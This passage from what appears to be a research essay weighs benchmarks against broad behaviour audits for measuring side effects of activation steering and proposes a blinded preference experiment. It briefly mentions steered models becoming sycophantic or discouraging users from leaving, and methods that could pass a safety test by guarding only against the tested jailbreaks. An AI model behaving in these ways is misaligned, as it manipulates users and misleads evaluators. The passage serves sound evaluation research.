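Benchmark questions have right answers, so a score doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation of "initiative" or "empathy". Benchmarks also make papers comparable, at least when the papers use the same questions and steer the target behavior equally strongly. Their scores are closely tied to usefulness, since hardly anyone wants a model that is worse at arithmetic, while a model that volunteers more suggestions may suit one operator and annoy another. Benchmarks also catch the most severe damage. In tests by Bao and colleagues, steering at every token left Qwen2.5-32B almost unable to do arithmetic, which is enough to reject that steering without 67 behavior scores.

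This argument is much stronger for tests with written answers than for multiple-choice tests. *Mind the Performance Gap*, which used only MMLU, acknowledges that the losses could be quite different in dialogue, creative writing or code.

The argument for audits is that most of what users notice can't be scored against an answer key. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become more sycophantic or now discourages users from leaving. Siu and colleagues found large changes in such behaviors while reasoning scores barely changed, and Ong and colleagues found them even when the text was fluent.

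Compute requirements are a weaker objection when an operator wants to deploy only one vector. The operator then needs only one row of the matrix, which takes 1,920 answers and roughly three GPU-hours. A full matrix takes about 128,000 answers and 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model, according to Ong and colleagues' figures.

Audits cover more behaviors than benchmark suites, but researchers still choose which behaviors to include, so audits can miss failures too. The list of 67 behaviors includes refusal but not refusal under jailbreaks, so that audit would have missed the main failure that Goyal and Daumé found. Audits also count changes without showing whether they are harmful. If steering makes answers longer, scores for examples, explanations and initiative may all rise, and the audit would count several changes where a user may see only one.

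### An experiment to decide between them

Benchmarks would be enough if they predicted the other side effects. Some evidence suggests they don't, since Yang and colleagues' ranking of methods changed depending on which side effect they measured, especially on the smaller of their two models. But this result doesn't show that the side effects benchmarks miss matter to anyone.

An experiment to decide between the two approaches would need an outcome measure that neither supplies. Researchers could steer one model toward several behaviors with several preservation methods, matching the methods' target effects on held-out prompts. They would run the usual benchmarks, the KL test and then a broad audit on each steered model. People would then compare steered and unsteered answers to real requests unrelated to the target behavior, without knowing which was which. As a control, some comparisons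 would use random directions with the same KL on neutral prompts, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Raj also matches controls this way.

An informative test would have people compare pairs of steered models with equal benchmark losses but very different audit results. If people liked both models equally, benchmarks would be enough for ordinary use, and the extra changes found in the audit would be mostly harmless. If people consistently preferred the model with fewer audited changes, preserving benchmark scores alone would not preserve what users care about. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes roughly 800 comparisons per pair, which is expensive but feasible for a few pairs.

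Ordinary users rarely try jailbreaks, so their preferences can't show whether steering has weakened a model's safety. Safety needs a separate test, with attacks that the researchers choose only after they have finalized every steering vector and strength. Otherwise a method could pass by protecting the model against only the attacks in the test.
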